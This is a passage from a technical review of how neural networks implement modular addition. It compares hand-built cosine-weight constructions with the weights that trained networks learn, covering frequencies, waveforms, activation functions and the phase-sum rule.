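about 0.006 at p = 97. With all 48 frequencies it is 145.5.

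For numbers of frequencies in between, the margin also depends on which ones the network has:

| Frequencies, p = 97 | Neurons | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 10 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 1 to 24 | 144 | 27.2 |
| 1 to 48 | 288 | 145.5 |

Frequencies 1 and 10 work much better together than 1 and 2. At frequency 1, the closest wrong answers are the correct answer's two neighbours, which frequency 10 separates from it by about a tenth of a turn. At frequency 10, the closest wrong answers are 29 places away, and frequency 1 puts them far from the correct answer. Frequencies 1 and 2 both leave the neighbours close to the correct answer. If a network has only one frequency and p is prime, the choice of frequency makes no difference, because changing it only rearranges the wrong answers.

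Part of the gain in the table comes from the larger number of neurons. If all 288 neurons had frequency 1, the margin would be 0.30, so spreading them over the 48 frequencies makes the margin about 480 times as large. Doubling every weight would also multiply the logits, and therefore the margin, by eight, so a fair comparison between networks has to hold the size of the weights fixed.

Morwani and colleagues do this with a norm that suits the cubic growth of the logits. They take the length of each neuron's full list of 3p weights, cube it, add the cubes over all neurons and take the cube root. For networks in which this number is at most 1, they prove that the margin cannot exceed

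√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

and that a network has to use every frequency to reach this maximum, a result they then use to explain what training produces. The balanced-phase construction reaches it too. If its waves have amplitude A, each neuron's list has length A√(3p/2), and the margin is 3pA³/2. Setting the norm of all 3(p − 1) neurons to 1 fixes A, and the margin then comes out at exactly the maximum. The theorem's width of 4(p − 1) is therefore more than the best margin needs.

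### Sharing the input weights

All these exact networks have separate input weights. Sharing them (U = V) forces α = β. If we call this common phase φ, the phase-sum rule gives an output phase of 2φ.

Sharing simplifies most of the conditions. The phases α + β, 2α and 2β all become 2φ, while 2(α + β), 3α + β and α + 3β become 4φ. Only two conditions are left for these six:

Σ e^(2iφ) = 0 and Σ e^(4iφ) = 0.

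Three neurons with φ = 0°, 120° and 240° are enough to meet them. But α − β is now 0 for every neuron, so the arrows for α − β all point the same way and cannot cancel. The terms that peak at 2n and 2m therefore stay in the logits at full strength.

With K neurons at each frequency, what remains at one frequency is

K · [½ cos(θ(n + m − q)) + ¼ cos(θ(2n − q)) + ¼ cos(θ(2m − q))].

Each of the three cosines, summed over the frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2, gives (p − 1)/2 at its own peak and −½ elsewhere. For odd p and two different inputs, the logits are therefore

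- K(p/4 − ½) at the correct answer n + m
- K(p/8 − ½) at 2n and at 2m
- −K/2 at every other answer.

He et al. prove this formula and call the result a flawed indicator function. The two side peaks are half as high as the signal, measured from the common background of −K/2.

For 60 + 50 modulo 97, the correct answer is 13 and the side peaks are at 23 and 3. With six neurons per frequency, the logits are 142.5 at 13, 69.75 at each side peak and −3 everywhere else. The margin is 72.75, exactly half the margin of the same 288 neurons with separate input weights. When the two inputs are equal, n + m, 2n and 2m are all equal, so the three peaks merge into one that is twice as high.

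He and colleagues state the requirements on the neurons as a definition, which needs two corrections. It requires the product of the input amplitude and the square of the output amplitude to be the same for every neuron. Since the network squares its input, the input amplitude should be squared instead of the output amplitude. The condition on the phases has the sum inside the exponential, which can never be zero. The sum should be outside, as in the two conditions above. The proposition is correct with these changes.

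The side peaks have another form that explains what sharing costs at a single frequency. Adding the two ¼ terms gives ½ cos(θ(n + m − q)) · cos(θ(n − m)), so the whole expression in square brackets equals

cos²(πf(n − m)/p) · cos(θ(n + m − q)).

The second factor has its peak in the right place, but the first can make the product very small. With separate weights, the corresponding factor contains α − β, so when it is small for one neuron, it can be large for another with different phases. With shared weights, every neuron at the same frequency has the same factor, so adding neurons with other phases does not help. At p = 97 and f = 1, the signal for two inputs that differ by 48 is about 0.03% of its full strength. Only neurons at other frequencies can compensate, because their factors are small for different pairs of inputs.

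If p is even, using all the frequencies is still not enough. On the clock, 1 and 7 sum to 8, but 2n and 2m are both 2, since 14 wraps around to 2. The two half-height side peaks therefore add up to one peak as high as the signal, and the network's outputs for 8 and 2 are tied. The same happens whenever the inputs differ by p/2. He and colleagues restrict their analysis to primes above 2 for simplicity, but this construction requires p to be odd.

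For odd p, the effect of the side peaks depends on the loss function. He et al. train with cross-entropy, which turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them. With waves of amplitude A, the margin is KpA³/8 when the two inputs differ, so every wrong answer's probability is at most e^(−KpA³/8) times that of the correct one. Larger weights can make this ratio arbitrarily small. Squared error, which Gromov used, compares the logits with a target of 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. Scaling the weights cannot remove the error from a side peak in this case, because the peak is always half as high as the signal.

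An exact spike with shared weights is still possible, but it needs neurons that don't follow the formula. Four extra neurons per frequency can cancel the side peaks. Each has an input list equal to a small constant plus the wave cos(4πfn/p + φ) and an output list equal to −cos(2πfq/p + φ), with a different φ for each neuron (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°). Squaring the constant and wave together gives one term in 2n alone and one in 2m alone, and the output weights give both the sign that cancels the side peaks. Summing over the four phases removes everything else these neurons add. A trained network could therefore avoid the side peaks if some of its input lists contained two frequencies, one of them 0.

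Sharing also makes the network give the same logits for (n, m) and (m, n), whatever its weights are. This is fine for addition but rules out subtraction. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) encountered a related limit when they trained networks on modular arithmetic with deliberately wrong labels. A network with shared input weights cannot memorise different random labels for a pair and its reverse. Their main experiments use separate input weights.

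## Hand-built networks tested: accuracy against width

With balanced phases, six neurons are enough to answer every pair correctly at p = 97. With random phases, the unwanted terms cancel only on average. The algebra gives the size of the leftover noise, but it doesn't directly give the number of neurons a network needs to answer correctly. Swaroop measured this at p = 97 by writing Gromov's cosine weights into networks of nine widths, with squaring neurons and with ReLU neurons, and testing each width on 40 random draws of the phases. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 1%.

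| Neurons | Squaring | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.5 | 4.2 |
| 32 | 61.5 | 13.2 |
| 64 | 95.6 | 36.5 |
| 96 | 99.65 | 58.5 |
| 128 | 99.97 | 74.8 |
| 192 | 100.00 | 92.2 |
| 256 | 100.00 | 97.9 |
| 384 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| 512 | 100.00 | 99.99 |

At 99.65% accuracy, the squaring network gets about 33 of the 9,409 pairs wrong, and at 99.97% it gets about 3 wrong. With 192 or more neurons, it averages fewer than 0.5 errors per network. A ReLU network with 512 neurons still gets about one pair wrong.

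The accuracy of narrow networks depends a good deal on the random draw. The standard deviation between squaring networks is 5 percentage points at 32 neurons, 1.5 at 64 and 0.2 at 96. ReLU networks vary most at 64 to 128 neurons, by 3 to 4 points.

### Signal and noise

The signal-to-noise ratio per neuron is 0.485 for squaring and 0.281 for ReLU. By the earlier calculation, a ReLU network should therefore need about three times as many neurons to do equally well. The measurements come close to that factor:

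| Squaring neurons | Accuracy | ReLU neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5 | 96 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 95.6 | 192 | 92.2 |
| 128 | 99.97 | 384 | 99.87 |

ReLU is slightly behind in every row, so the true factor is a little above three.

The sizes of the signal and the noise also give a rough prediction of accuracy. In the squaring network with 96 neurons, one of which has frequency 0 and does nothing useful, the correct logit has a signal of 47.5, and the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of about 10. The highest of the 96 wrong logits will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at around 24, and the correct logit usually stays above that. If the noise were normally distributed and independent from one answer to the next, the network would get about 98% of the pairs right. The measured accuracy is 99.65%, so the estimate predicts about five times too many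 errors.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the shape of the noise. With s for the sum of a neuron's two input angles and d for their difference, its contribution to the correct logit is

(1 + cos d) · (1 + cos s) · cos s.

A neuron's contribution to the correct logit can be as high as 4 but never lower than −½. A few neurons with negative contributions therefore can't lower the logit very far, and very low totals are rarer than a bell curve implies.

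Missing frequencies also matter in the narrowest networks. A network with 16 neurons has only frequencies 0 to 15. Excluding frequency 0, the signal is 7.5 at the correct answer and 6.3 at each of its two neighbours, so the margin would be small even if the phases removed all the noise. Random frequencies would usually distinguish neighbouring answers better at this width, but Swaroop gives no separate figures for them.

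### Why ReLU works, and what it costs

ReLU doesn't square anything, so it may seem odd that it can use these weights at all. The explanation, which He and colleagues give in a footnote, is that ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value:

ReLU(h) = ½h + ½|h|.

The straight line is an odd function, meaning that it changes sign when h does, while the absolute value is even, like the square, and stays the same when h changes sign.

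The linear half contributes only noise. Multiplying cos x + cos y by the output wave gives four waves, with leftover phases −α, −β, 2α + β and α + 2β. Each phase depends on α or β, which are random, so all four waves average to zero.

The absolute value supplies the signal. The sum of the two input waves is a product of two cosines, so

|cos x + cos y| = 2 · |cos((x + y)/2)| · |cos((x − y)/2)|.

An absolute cosine repeats twice as often as the cosine itself, and its Fourier series begins

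|cos u| = 2/π + (4/(3π)) · cos 2u − …

The product therefore contains cos(x + y), the wave the network needs, with a coefficient of 16/(3π²), or about 0.54. With squaring, the coefficient is 1. The ½ in front of |h| and another ½ from multiplying by the output wave reduce the ReLU signal to 0.135.

The linear half of this split accounts for much of the extra width. It adds ⅛ to the variance of a ReLU neuron's contribution, more than half of the total of 0.232, and adds nothing to the mean. If the neurons computed |h| instead, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0.41, and the network would need only about 1.4 times the width of a squaring network. Two ReLU neurons whose input phases differ by π can together compute |h|, because their summed inputs are h and −h, and ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) = |h|. Both neurons have the same output phase because the π shifts in the two input phases add up to a full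 turn.

He and colleagues tested the role of the activation's even part by replacing the activation in a network they had already trained with ReLU, at p = 23. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ or x⁸, and fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. The even part also matters for hand-written weights, because with random phases and a purely odd activation, the mean signal is exactly zero, so extra width can't help.

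Tanh, an S-shaped activation function, is purely odd, and evidence is mixed on whether networks can learn modular addition with it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports very low test accuracy for trained tanh networks, while Swaroop's reached 99.6%. One possible reason is that Swaroop's networks had biases. A bias shifts a neuron's input away from the centre of the tanh curve, and around that shifted point the curve has an even part. Whatever the reason, a trained tanh network that succeeds can't be using the unmodified random-phase construction.

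For ReLU at practical widths, the experiments are much more informative than the error bound in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, because even in the best case the bound requires about forty times the width at which Swaroop measured 99.99% accuracy.

### The earlier width curves

Gromov had already plotted accuracy against width for several activations in 2023. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the hand-written weights also reach 100% accuracy, but only when the network is very wide.

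GELU's poor showing is probably a matter of scale. Gromov's networks divide each neuron's summed input by √(2p), which is about 14 at p = 97. With squaring or ReLU, this only rescales the logits. GELU, however, changes shape with the size of its input. Close to zero it is approximately

GELU(h) ≈ ½h + 0.4h²,

and for inputs this small the linear term is much larger than the square. The signal comes from the square and nearly all the noise from the linear term. On these figures a GELU network would need well over a hundred times as many neurons as a squaring network. Without the division its inputs would range up to 2 in size, where GELU is much closer to ReLU, and most of this handicap should disappear.

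Gromov also found that networks trained on half the pairs reached perfect test accuracy at a smaller width than networks with hand-written weights and random phases. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random ones. In Swaroop's experiments, trained ReLU networks with 192 neurons also did better, scoring above 99% in all three runs, compared with 92.2% for random phases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phases, though, because training can also change the amplitudes and shapes of the waves.

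### Square waves instead of cosines

Swaroop also built networks from square waves, because the input weights of the trained ReLU networks looked more like square waves than cosines. A square wave here is +1 where the cosine is positive and −1 where it is negative. One version has square waves in the two input lists and cosines in the output list, and another has square waves in all three. The phases are random and follow the phase-sum rule, as before.

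| Neurons | Activation | All cosines | Square inputs, cosine outputs | All square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ReLU | 13.2 | 19.4 | 14.2 |
| 64 | ReLU | 36.5 | 44.5 | 33.1 |
| 128 | ReLU | 74.8 | 79.7 | 65.1 |
| 256 | ReLU | 97.9 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| 32 | Squaring | 61.5 | 43.5 | 31.8 |
| 64 | Squaring | 95.6 | 80.2 | 65.4 |
| 128 | Squaring | 99.97 | 98.6 | 94.1 |
| 256 | Squaring | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.93 |

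With ReLU, square inputs and cosine outputs work best at every width. Each neuron's summed input is 2, 0 or −2, so it outputs 2 when both input weights are positive, which happens for about a quarter of the pairs, and 0 otherwise. Switching from cosine to square inputs raises the mean contribution to the correct logit by half, from 0.135 to 0.203, and the standard deviation by about 41%. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves slightly, from 0.281 to 0.299, so the network should need about 12% fewer neurons.

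Square outputs lower the ratio by more than square inputs raise it, so it falls to 0.258 when all three lists are square. Swaroop notes that the networks rank in the same order by this ratio as by accuracy. This holds from 64 neurons on, but at 16 and 32 neurons the all-square networks are slightly more accurate than the all-cosine ones, by no more than the usual variation between draws.

Swaroop proves that all three constructions approach perfect accuracy as width grows. The proof for the all-square version needs an extra step because a neuron's average contribution is a wave made of parabolic arcs instead of a cosine. Near its peak, the wave equals ¼ − Δ²/π², where Δ is the neuron's angular distance from the correct answer. The sum of these waves over all the frequencies isn't exactly zero at the wrong answers, so Swaroop also has to show that the remainder stays well below the signal.

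With squaring neurons, cosines are clearly more accurate. The signal-to-noise ratio explains only part of the difference. It is 0.485 for cosines and 0.443 for square inputs with cosine outputs, so the square inputs should need about 20% more neurons. In the table, it takes roughly 100 neurons with square inputs to match 64 with cosines, which is closer to 50% more. The rest of the difference is probably again due to the limit on how far one neuron can lower the correct logit, which is ½ for a cosine neuron and 4 for one with square inputs.

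Swaroop suggests that this difference may be why square waves appear in training with ReLU and not with squaring. This is plausible, but the table supports it only modestly. At 256 neurons, the width of the main trained networks, square inputs improve a ReLU network's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Training also minimises a loss and can adjust the phases, which is a different problem from maximising accuracy with random phases.

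### Fewer frequencies or a narrower range of phases

He and colleagues tested what happens when a hand-built network lacks some of the frequencies or phases. Their networks have shared input weights and evenly spread phases, and they use p = 23, which gives 11 frequencies. They measured the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the pairs. A network that gave all 23 answers the same probability would have a loss of 3.14.

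For each number of frequencies, the figure is an average over every possible choice of that many:

| Frequencies | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

He et al. describe this as a comparison at a fixed size of 128 neurons, but the published losses don't fit that. According to the formula for shared weights, 128 squaring neurons at a single frequency would have a loss of about 0.55. With only 11 or 12 neurons, which is one frequency's share of the 128, the formula gives an average loss of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 0.020 across the 11 frequencies, and both match the published values. It therefore looks as if removing a frequency also removed its neurons. That would make the benefit of extra frequencies look larger than it is at a fixed width, although the main conclusion still holds because even 0.55 is far larger than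 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Since p is odd, a network with a single frequency and balanced phases still gives the correct answer the highest logit on every pair. Its loss is high because that logit's lead is very small for some pairs, so the network assigns the correct answer a low probability.

In the second test, the networks had all 11 frequencies, but the phases covered only part of the circle. The last column gives a calculated quantity that helps explain the results.

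| Range of phases | Loss | Leftover in the first phase condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4π | 4.82 | 76% |
| 0.8π | 0.0020 | 23% |
| 1.2π | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 16% |
| 1.6π | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| 2π | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0% |

At 0.4π the loss is higher than that of a network that gives every answer equal probability. The unwanted terms are so large that the network often assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

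Widening the range from 1.2π to 1.6π makes the loss about 300 times as large, so the series is not monotone. He and colleagues don't comment on this, but the conditions for shared weights account for it. The first condition is that the arrows e^(2iφ) cancel. They turn twice as fast as the phase φ, so they complete one turn and cancel fully when φ has covered half the circle. They then start a second turn and cancel fully again only when φ reaches 2π. For phases spread evenly over a range L, the fraction left over is |sin L|/L, which gives the percentages in the table and puts the five ranges in the same order as the losses. The second condition, on e^(4iφ), also holds exactly at L = π. A range of π, which the test did not include, should therefore do as well as the full circle.

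## Trained weights: waveform and frequency spectrum

The hand-specified formula predicts that each of a trained neuron's three weight lists is a cosine, that all three have the same frequency, and that the neurons together use every frequency. Researchers have tested these predictions by measuring the weights of trained networks, separately from the rule for the phases.

### Measuring a spectrum

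The usual method is to apply the discrete Fourier transform to each weight list, find the frequency with the largest amplitude (the dominant frequency) and measure how far it dominates. Gromov did this with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a statistic from physics:

IPR = Σ_f |ŵ[f]|⁴ / (Σ_f |ŵ[f]|²)².

The IPR is the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the total squared amplitude. For example, suppose a list on seven points has amplitude 3 at frequency 1, amplitude 1 at frequency 2 and nothing else. The squared amplitudes are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the IPR is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the amplitudes at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 were equal, the IPR would be 1/3.

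This example counts f and p − f as one frequency. The formula sums over them separately, which halves each share and therefore the IPR, so a pure cosine has an IPR of 1/2 and the example has 0.41. Doshi et al. give the range of the IPR as 1/p to 1, but with separate counting only a constant list reaches 1. He et al. split each frequency into a sine and a cosine coefficient. If the IPR is calculated directly from these coefficients, a pure cosine has an IPR from 1/2 to 1, depending on its phase. IPR values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

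Swaroop uses a periodicity score instead, which is the largest amplitude divided by the average amplitude over all non-zero frequencies. For p = 97, ideal lists have these values:

| List of 97 weights | IPR, counting f and p − f separately | Periodicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.50 | 48 |
| Square wave | 0.33 | 15.8 |
| Random numbers | 0.02 | 2 to 3 |

The square wave scores lower than the cosine because it also contains odd multiples of its frequency, called harmonics. The third harmonic, at 3f, has a third of the main amplitude, the fifth has a fifth, and so on. A value below the cosine's can therefore come from either noise or a different shape. The periodicity score is much more sensitive to noise than the IPR. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of a fifth of the cosine's amplitude lowers the periodicity score from 48 to about 18, but the IPR only from 0.50 to 0.43.

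Both measures also ignore the size of the weights, so a neuron whose weights have shrunk almost to zero can still look periodic.

The main experiments differ in most of their settings, although all of them used the optimiser AdamW:

| Study | p | Neurons | Activation | Input weights | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | 97 | 500 | Squaring | Separate | 50% |
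| He and colleagues | 23 | 512 | ReLU | Shared | All |
| Swaroop | 97 | 256 | ReLU | Separate | 30% |

### Squaring networks

Gromov plotted the average IPR of the input weights during a training run, also with AdamW. The text doesn't give the modulus, width or data split for this run. The IPR rises slowly at first, then faster around the time of grokking. It keeps rising after the network reaches 100% test accuracy, then levels off below the value for the hand-written weights. Gromov attributes the gap to noise in the trained weights and reports that more training and more data make it smaller.

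The IPR squares each frequency's share of the squared amplitude, so the gap between the trained network's IPR and the formula's overstates the amount of noise. If the IPR levels off at 80% of the formula's value, and the noise is spread thinly over many frequencies, about 89% of the squared amplitude is still at the dominant frequency.

An average can also hide two different kinds of neuron, so Doshi and colleagues computed an IPR for each neuron, averaged over its three weight lists, and plotted histograms. With correct labels and weight decay, the whole histogram moves from low to high values as the network groks. They then replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones and trained without regularization. The network still reached nearly 100% test accuracy, but it also memorised the wrong labels, and the histogram had two peaks, one for clearly periodic neurons and one for the others.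 A natural guess is that the non-periodic neurons store the wrong labels, and the researchers tested this by removing neurons.

Weight decay shifted the neurons towards the high hump. At the strongest setting in this comparison, the low hump almost disappeared and the network stopped fitting the wrong labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the low-IPR neurons in place but reduced their influence on the result. The spectrum of the weights therefore depends on how the network is regularised, even among networks with test accuracy near 100%.

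Swaroop also trained squaring networks with 256 neurons on 30% of the pairs. About 47% of the neurons died, meaning their weights fell below 0.0001. Of the roughly 136 that survived, 81 had a periodicity score above 7.5, Swaroop's threshold for a "structured" neuron. Including dead neurons raises the structured count to 151, but this is misleading because the extra 70 contribute nothing. The networks still got 99.6% of the held-out pairs right.

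### Cosines or square waves with ReLU?

For ReLU, the two most detailed studies disagree about the shape of the wave. In one, He et al. trained on all 529 input pairs for p = 23 and report that each of the 512 neurons has a single large entry in its spectrum. They plot the weights of three neurons with fitted cosines on top, and the curves almost coincide for both the input and the output weights.

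Swaroop also finds that one frequency dominates. Over 15 training runs, the dominant frequency was the same in all three weight lists for 95.9% of neurons and for every structured neuron. If the three frequencies were unrelated, they would match in about 0.04% of neurons. About nine neurons in ten were structured, and the others had smaller output weights. When Swaroop added wrong labels to the training data, fewer neurons were structured, but the three frequencies still matched in every one of them.

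This agreement develops late in training. When the networks had just fitted the training pairs, none of the ReLU neurons was structured, and the average periodicity score of 2.57 was no higher than for random numbers. Even then, the three dominant frequencies matched in 16% of neurons, far more than expected by chance.

Swaroop's findings differ from those of He and colleagues in the input weights, which Swaroop describes as near-binary square waves. Most of these weights are close to one of two values, one positive and one negative, and intermediate values occur only near the sign changes. Swaroop did not analyse the shape of the output weights.

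Bimodality, as Swaroop uses the term, is the fraction of weights within 10% of the typical high or low value. It is about 0.30 for an exact cosine and 1 for a square wave. It is 0.68 for the ReLU networks and 0.27 for the surviving neurons in the squaring networks, so the surviving neurons' weights are much more like cosines than those of the ReLU networks.

The second is the size of the harmonics. In the widest ReLU networks, the third harmonic averages 0.22 of the main amplitude and the fifth 0.07, while the other harmonics Swaroop measured are at 0.04 to 0.06. A square wave would have 0.33 and 0.20, and a cosine would have no harmonics. The third harmonic is clearly present, but the fifth is barely larger than the others measured.

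A square wave with sloping sides fits these numbers quite well. If the wave is flat for 60 degrees on either side of each peak and trough and runs in a straight line between the flat parts, its third harmonic is 0.22, its fifth is 0.04, and about 70% of its values count as near the extremes. The sloping sides also match the intermediate values near the sign changes.

The third measurement is a statistical test. For each neuron, Swaroop computed the mean squared distance from the weights to an ideal square wave and subtracted the distance to an ideal cosine. This difference was significantly lower for structured neurons than for unstructured ones in all 15 runs, and Swaroop concludes that the structured weights fit a square wave better than a cosine. The test doesn't establish this, because it only compares the two groups with each other. The average difference for the unstructured neurons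 was 0.033, which favours the cosine, so the structured neurons could be well below that and still be closer to a cosine.

They probably are. At the typical weight amplitude of 0.45, the difference for the wave with sloping sides would be about 0.014, again in favour of the cosine. A single cosine accounts for 95% of that wave's variance. Whether to call it a square wave or a flattened cosine is partly a matter of taste, but the flat top is real and the formula doesn't predict it.

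### Why the waveforms might differ

ReLU itself gives a reason for flat tops. Suppose the phases are evenly spread, the output weights are cosines, and both input lists follow the same wave w(x), where x is the angle from the peak. Suppose also that w falls steadily from peak to trough and that its lower half mirrors its upper half. The average contribution of a ReLU neuron to the correct logit is then

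(1/(2π²)) ∫ w(x) · sin(2|x|) dx,

with the integral running once around the circle. For a cosine this gives 4/(3π²), the value from before.

The factor sin(2|x|) is zero at the peak and largest 45 degrees away from it. Weight at the peak adds no signal, because when one input is there, the neuron is active for almost every value of the other input and its contributions cancel out. If the sum of the squared weights is fixed, the best wave of this kind is flat for about 67 degrees on either side of the peak and then drops to zero at 90 degrees. It gives 10% more signal than a cosine of the same size and 4% more than a perfect square wave. Its third and fifth harmonics are 0.27 and 0.10, not far from the measured 0.22 and 0.07.

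With squaring neurons, only the main frequency of the input waves contributes to the signal, so any harmonics are wasted and a cosine is best. This fits Swaroop's comparison of activations, in which the third harmonic was much stronger with ReLU than with squaring, tanh, GELU or SiLU (another smooth variant of ReLU). However, the calculation covers only the average signal, and training minimises a loss that also depends on the noise.

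It also makes the cosines of He and colleagues harder to explain. Averaged over all pairs, the same calculation applies to networks with shared input weights, so theirs should gain from flat tops too. Several differences between the experiments could be responsible:

- **Weight decay.** A 10% gain in signal for the same weight size matters most when something keeps the weights small. Swaroop used a strong weight decay of 1.0 and trained for up to 500,000 steps. He and colleagues give no weight decay for their main run.
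- **Training data.** One network saw 30% of the pairs and the other saw all of them.
- **Shared input weights.** Sharing leaves the average signal unchanged but changes how it varies from pair to pair, and the loss depends on that variation.
- **Modulus.** Swaroop found similar waves at seven other moduli from 61 to 149, but did not go as low as 23.

Width is a less likely explanation. He et al. had about 47 neurons per frequency and Swaroop about 5, but in Swaroop's tests the weights became more like square waves as the networks got wider, up to 512 neurons. The small modulus can't simply have hidden the flat tops either. At p = 23, the points of a wave are less than 16 degrees apart, and a cosine fitted to the sloping-sided wave would overshoot it by about a fifth at the peak, which would be visible in the plots.

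Weight decay seems the most plausible of the four, but neither paper varies it while measuring the waveform of ReLU weights on correctly labelled data. He and colleagues trained a second network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0, and its IPR rose during grokking. But a wave with sloping sides has an IPR only about a tenth below a cosine's, so the rise is inconclusive. A direct test would change one setting at a time in one of the two setups and measure the third harmonic.

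McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) also found waves close to cosines. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they fitted sine waves to the summed inputs of neurons in ReLU networks and transformers. In networks with one hidden layer, a single sine wave fitted most neurons well, and the fit improved with width because secondary frequencies faded. This trend with width is the opposite of the one Swaroop found for the third harmonic. The two results may be compatible, since a sine wave can still closely fit a wave with a slightly flattened top, but the trends are hard to reconcile without measuring both in the same networks.

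### Does training use every frequency?

The hand-written weights use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. So do the trained networks of He and colleagues, whose 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies. In Swaroop's networks, the dominant frequencies are spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48.

Full coverage could arise by chance. If each of 512 neurons picked one of 11 frequencies at random, the chance of missing any would be negligible. With about 233 structured neurons and 48 frequencies, random choice would miss fewer than one frequency on average. Covering the spectrum therefore doesn't require one neuron's frequency to depend on the others'. This agrees with He and colleagues' account of training from small initial weights, in which frequencies compete within each neuron and the one that wins depends largely on that neuron's own starting weights. Narrow trained networks would better test whether neurons'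 frequencies depend on each other, because with 96 neurons, random choice would miss about six of the 48 frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies used by networks trained at moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer used about p/2, as the formula does. Adding either a second hidden layer or a learned embedding, which turns each number into 128 trainable values before it reaches the neurons, sharply reduced the count. In networks with embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p over a wide range of prime and composite moduli. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used five frequencies out of 56, fits this pattern.

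McCracken and colleagues also prove that so few frequencies can be enough. In their model, the network has m frequencies chosen at random, and each adds a cosine of height 1 that peaks at the correct answer. The correct logit is then m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 97, six frequencies give a 90% chance that the lead is more than a tenth of the correct logit, and seven are enough for p = 970.

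The theorem explains why a few frequencies work but not why training settles on them. A network with one-hot inputs could also work with six frequencies, but it uses nearly all of the available ones. Each frequency needs at most two of the embedding's 128 values, one for its cosine and one for its sine, so all the frequencies at these moduli would fit, and lack of room isn't the reason for using only a few. One possible explanation is that all the neurons read from the same embedding, so a frequency that becomes stronger than the others there is available to every neuron, whereas neurons with one-hot inputs each learn their own frequency. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the change occurs.

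The trained networks also departed from the formula in two smaller ways. At p = 66, they learned frequencies that share a factor with the modulus more often than others, while the formula treats all frequencies alike. In very wide networks, a few neurons learned waves with half-integer frequencies, which don't complete a whole number of cycles in p steps.

### One neuron in a transformer

Individual neurons may still follow the formula even where few frequencies survive. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trains a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59, with some of the numbers given as variables. The model might see "b = 17" early in a sequence and then have to compute b + 19. Training uses AdamW and holds out about 30% of the addition pairs. The attention layers look up the values of the variables, and a layer of 512 neurons does the addition. That part of the network, run on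 its own, gets 99.94% of all pairs right.

Exoo and colleagues plot the summed input of one of these neurons, number 70, for all pairs of numbers. They compare it with the sum of two cosines that Gromov's formula predicts at frequency 11 and describe the match as near-perfect. The plot covers only the input side of one neuron from one training run, so it doesn't test the output weights or their phase.

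Their other measurements suggest that the input phases α and β should be equal here. The neurons receive almost exactly the sum of two lists, one for each number, and the same matrices produce both. This is the same as sharing the input weights, so the version of the formula with side peaks at 2n and 2m applies.

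## Trained weights: phases and amplitudes

To follow the formula, a trained network needs the right phases as well as clean waves at the right frequencies. Each output phase should equal α + β, and α and β should cover the circle in a way that cancels the unwanted terms. The formula also gives every wave the same amplitude.

### Reading a phase from a list of weights

The phase of a weight list is the angle of its Fourier coefficient ŵ[f] at the dominant frequency. For example, if seven weights give the coefficient 3 + 3i, the phase is 45° and the amplitude is (2/7) · √18, or about 1.21.

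All p weights contribute to the coefficient, so noise largely averages out. At p = 97, random noise a fifth as large as the amplitude typically shifts the phase by less than 2 degrees. A flat top doesn't shift the phase if the wave is symmetric about its peak. However, the method returns a phase for any list of weights, even one with no wave in it, so the phases of very weak or noisy neurons are unreliable.

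### The phase-sum rule

Gromov computed α + β minus the output phase for each neuron in several trained networks and plotted histograms. The values cluster strongly around zero, and more tightly after training with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

Swaroop measured the agreement with circular correlation, which compares the sines of angles and so treats phases of 1° and 359° as only 2° apart. An ordinary correlation would treat them as far apart. Circular correlation is 1 if one angle follows the other exactly, apart from a fixed shift, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Among the structured neurons of 15 ReLU networks, the correlation between α + β and the output phase was 0.9986.

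When the phases cover the circle evenly, a common version of this statistic equals the average of cos δ, where δ is a neuron's error in the phase-sum rule. The signal is also proportional to cos δ. A correlation of 0.9986 means errors of about 3 degrees, which reduce the network's signal by only 0.14%. The correlation would still be 1 if every neuron missed the rule by the same angle, but the points in Swaroop's scatter plot lie along the line where the two sides of the rule are equal, so there is no such shared error.

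The rule also holds when up to 30% of the training labels are corrupted. The correlation among structured neurons stayed at 0.996 or higher, even though the most heavily corrupted networks failed on nearly all held-out pairs. Swaroop selected the structured neurons by the periodicity of one input list, not by their phases, so the selection doesn't explain the agreement.

GELU and SiLU networks follow the rule just as closely. For squaring networks, the correlation is 0.94 over all neurons and about 1.00 without dead neurons, whose phases are meaningless. The rule also begins to hold early in training. When the ReLU networks had just fitted the training pairs and still got none of the held-out pairs right, the correlation over all neurons was 0.68. In squaring networks it was 0.86 at that stage.

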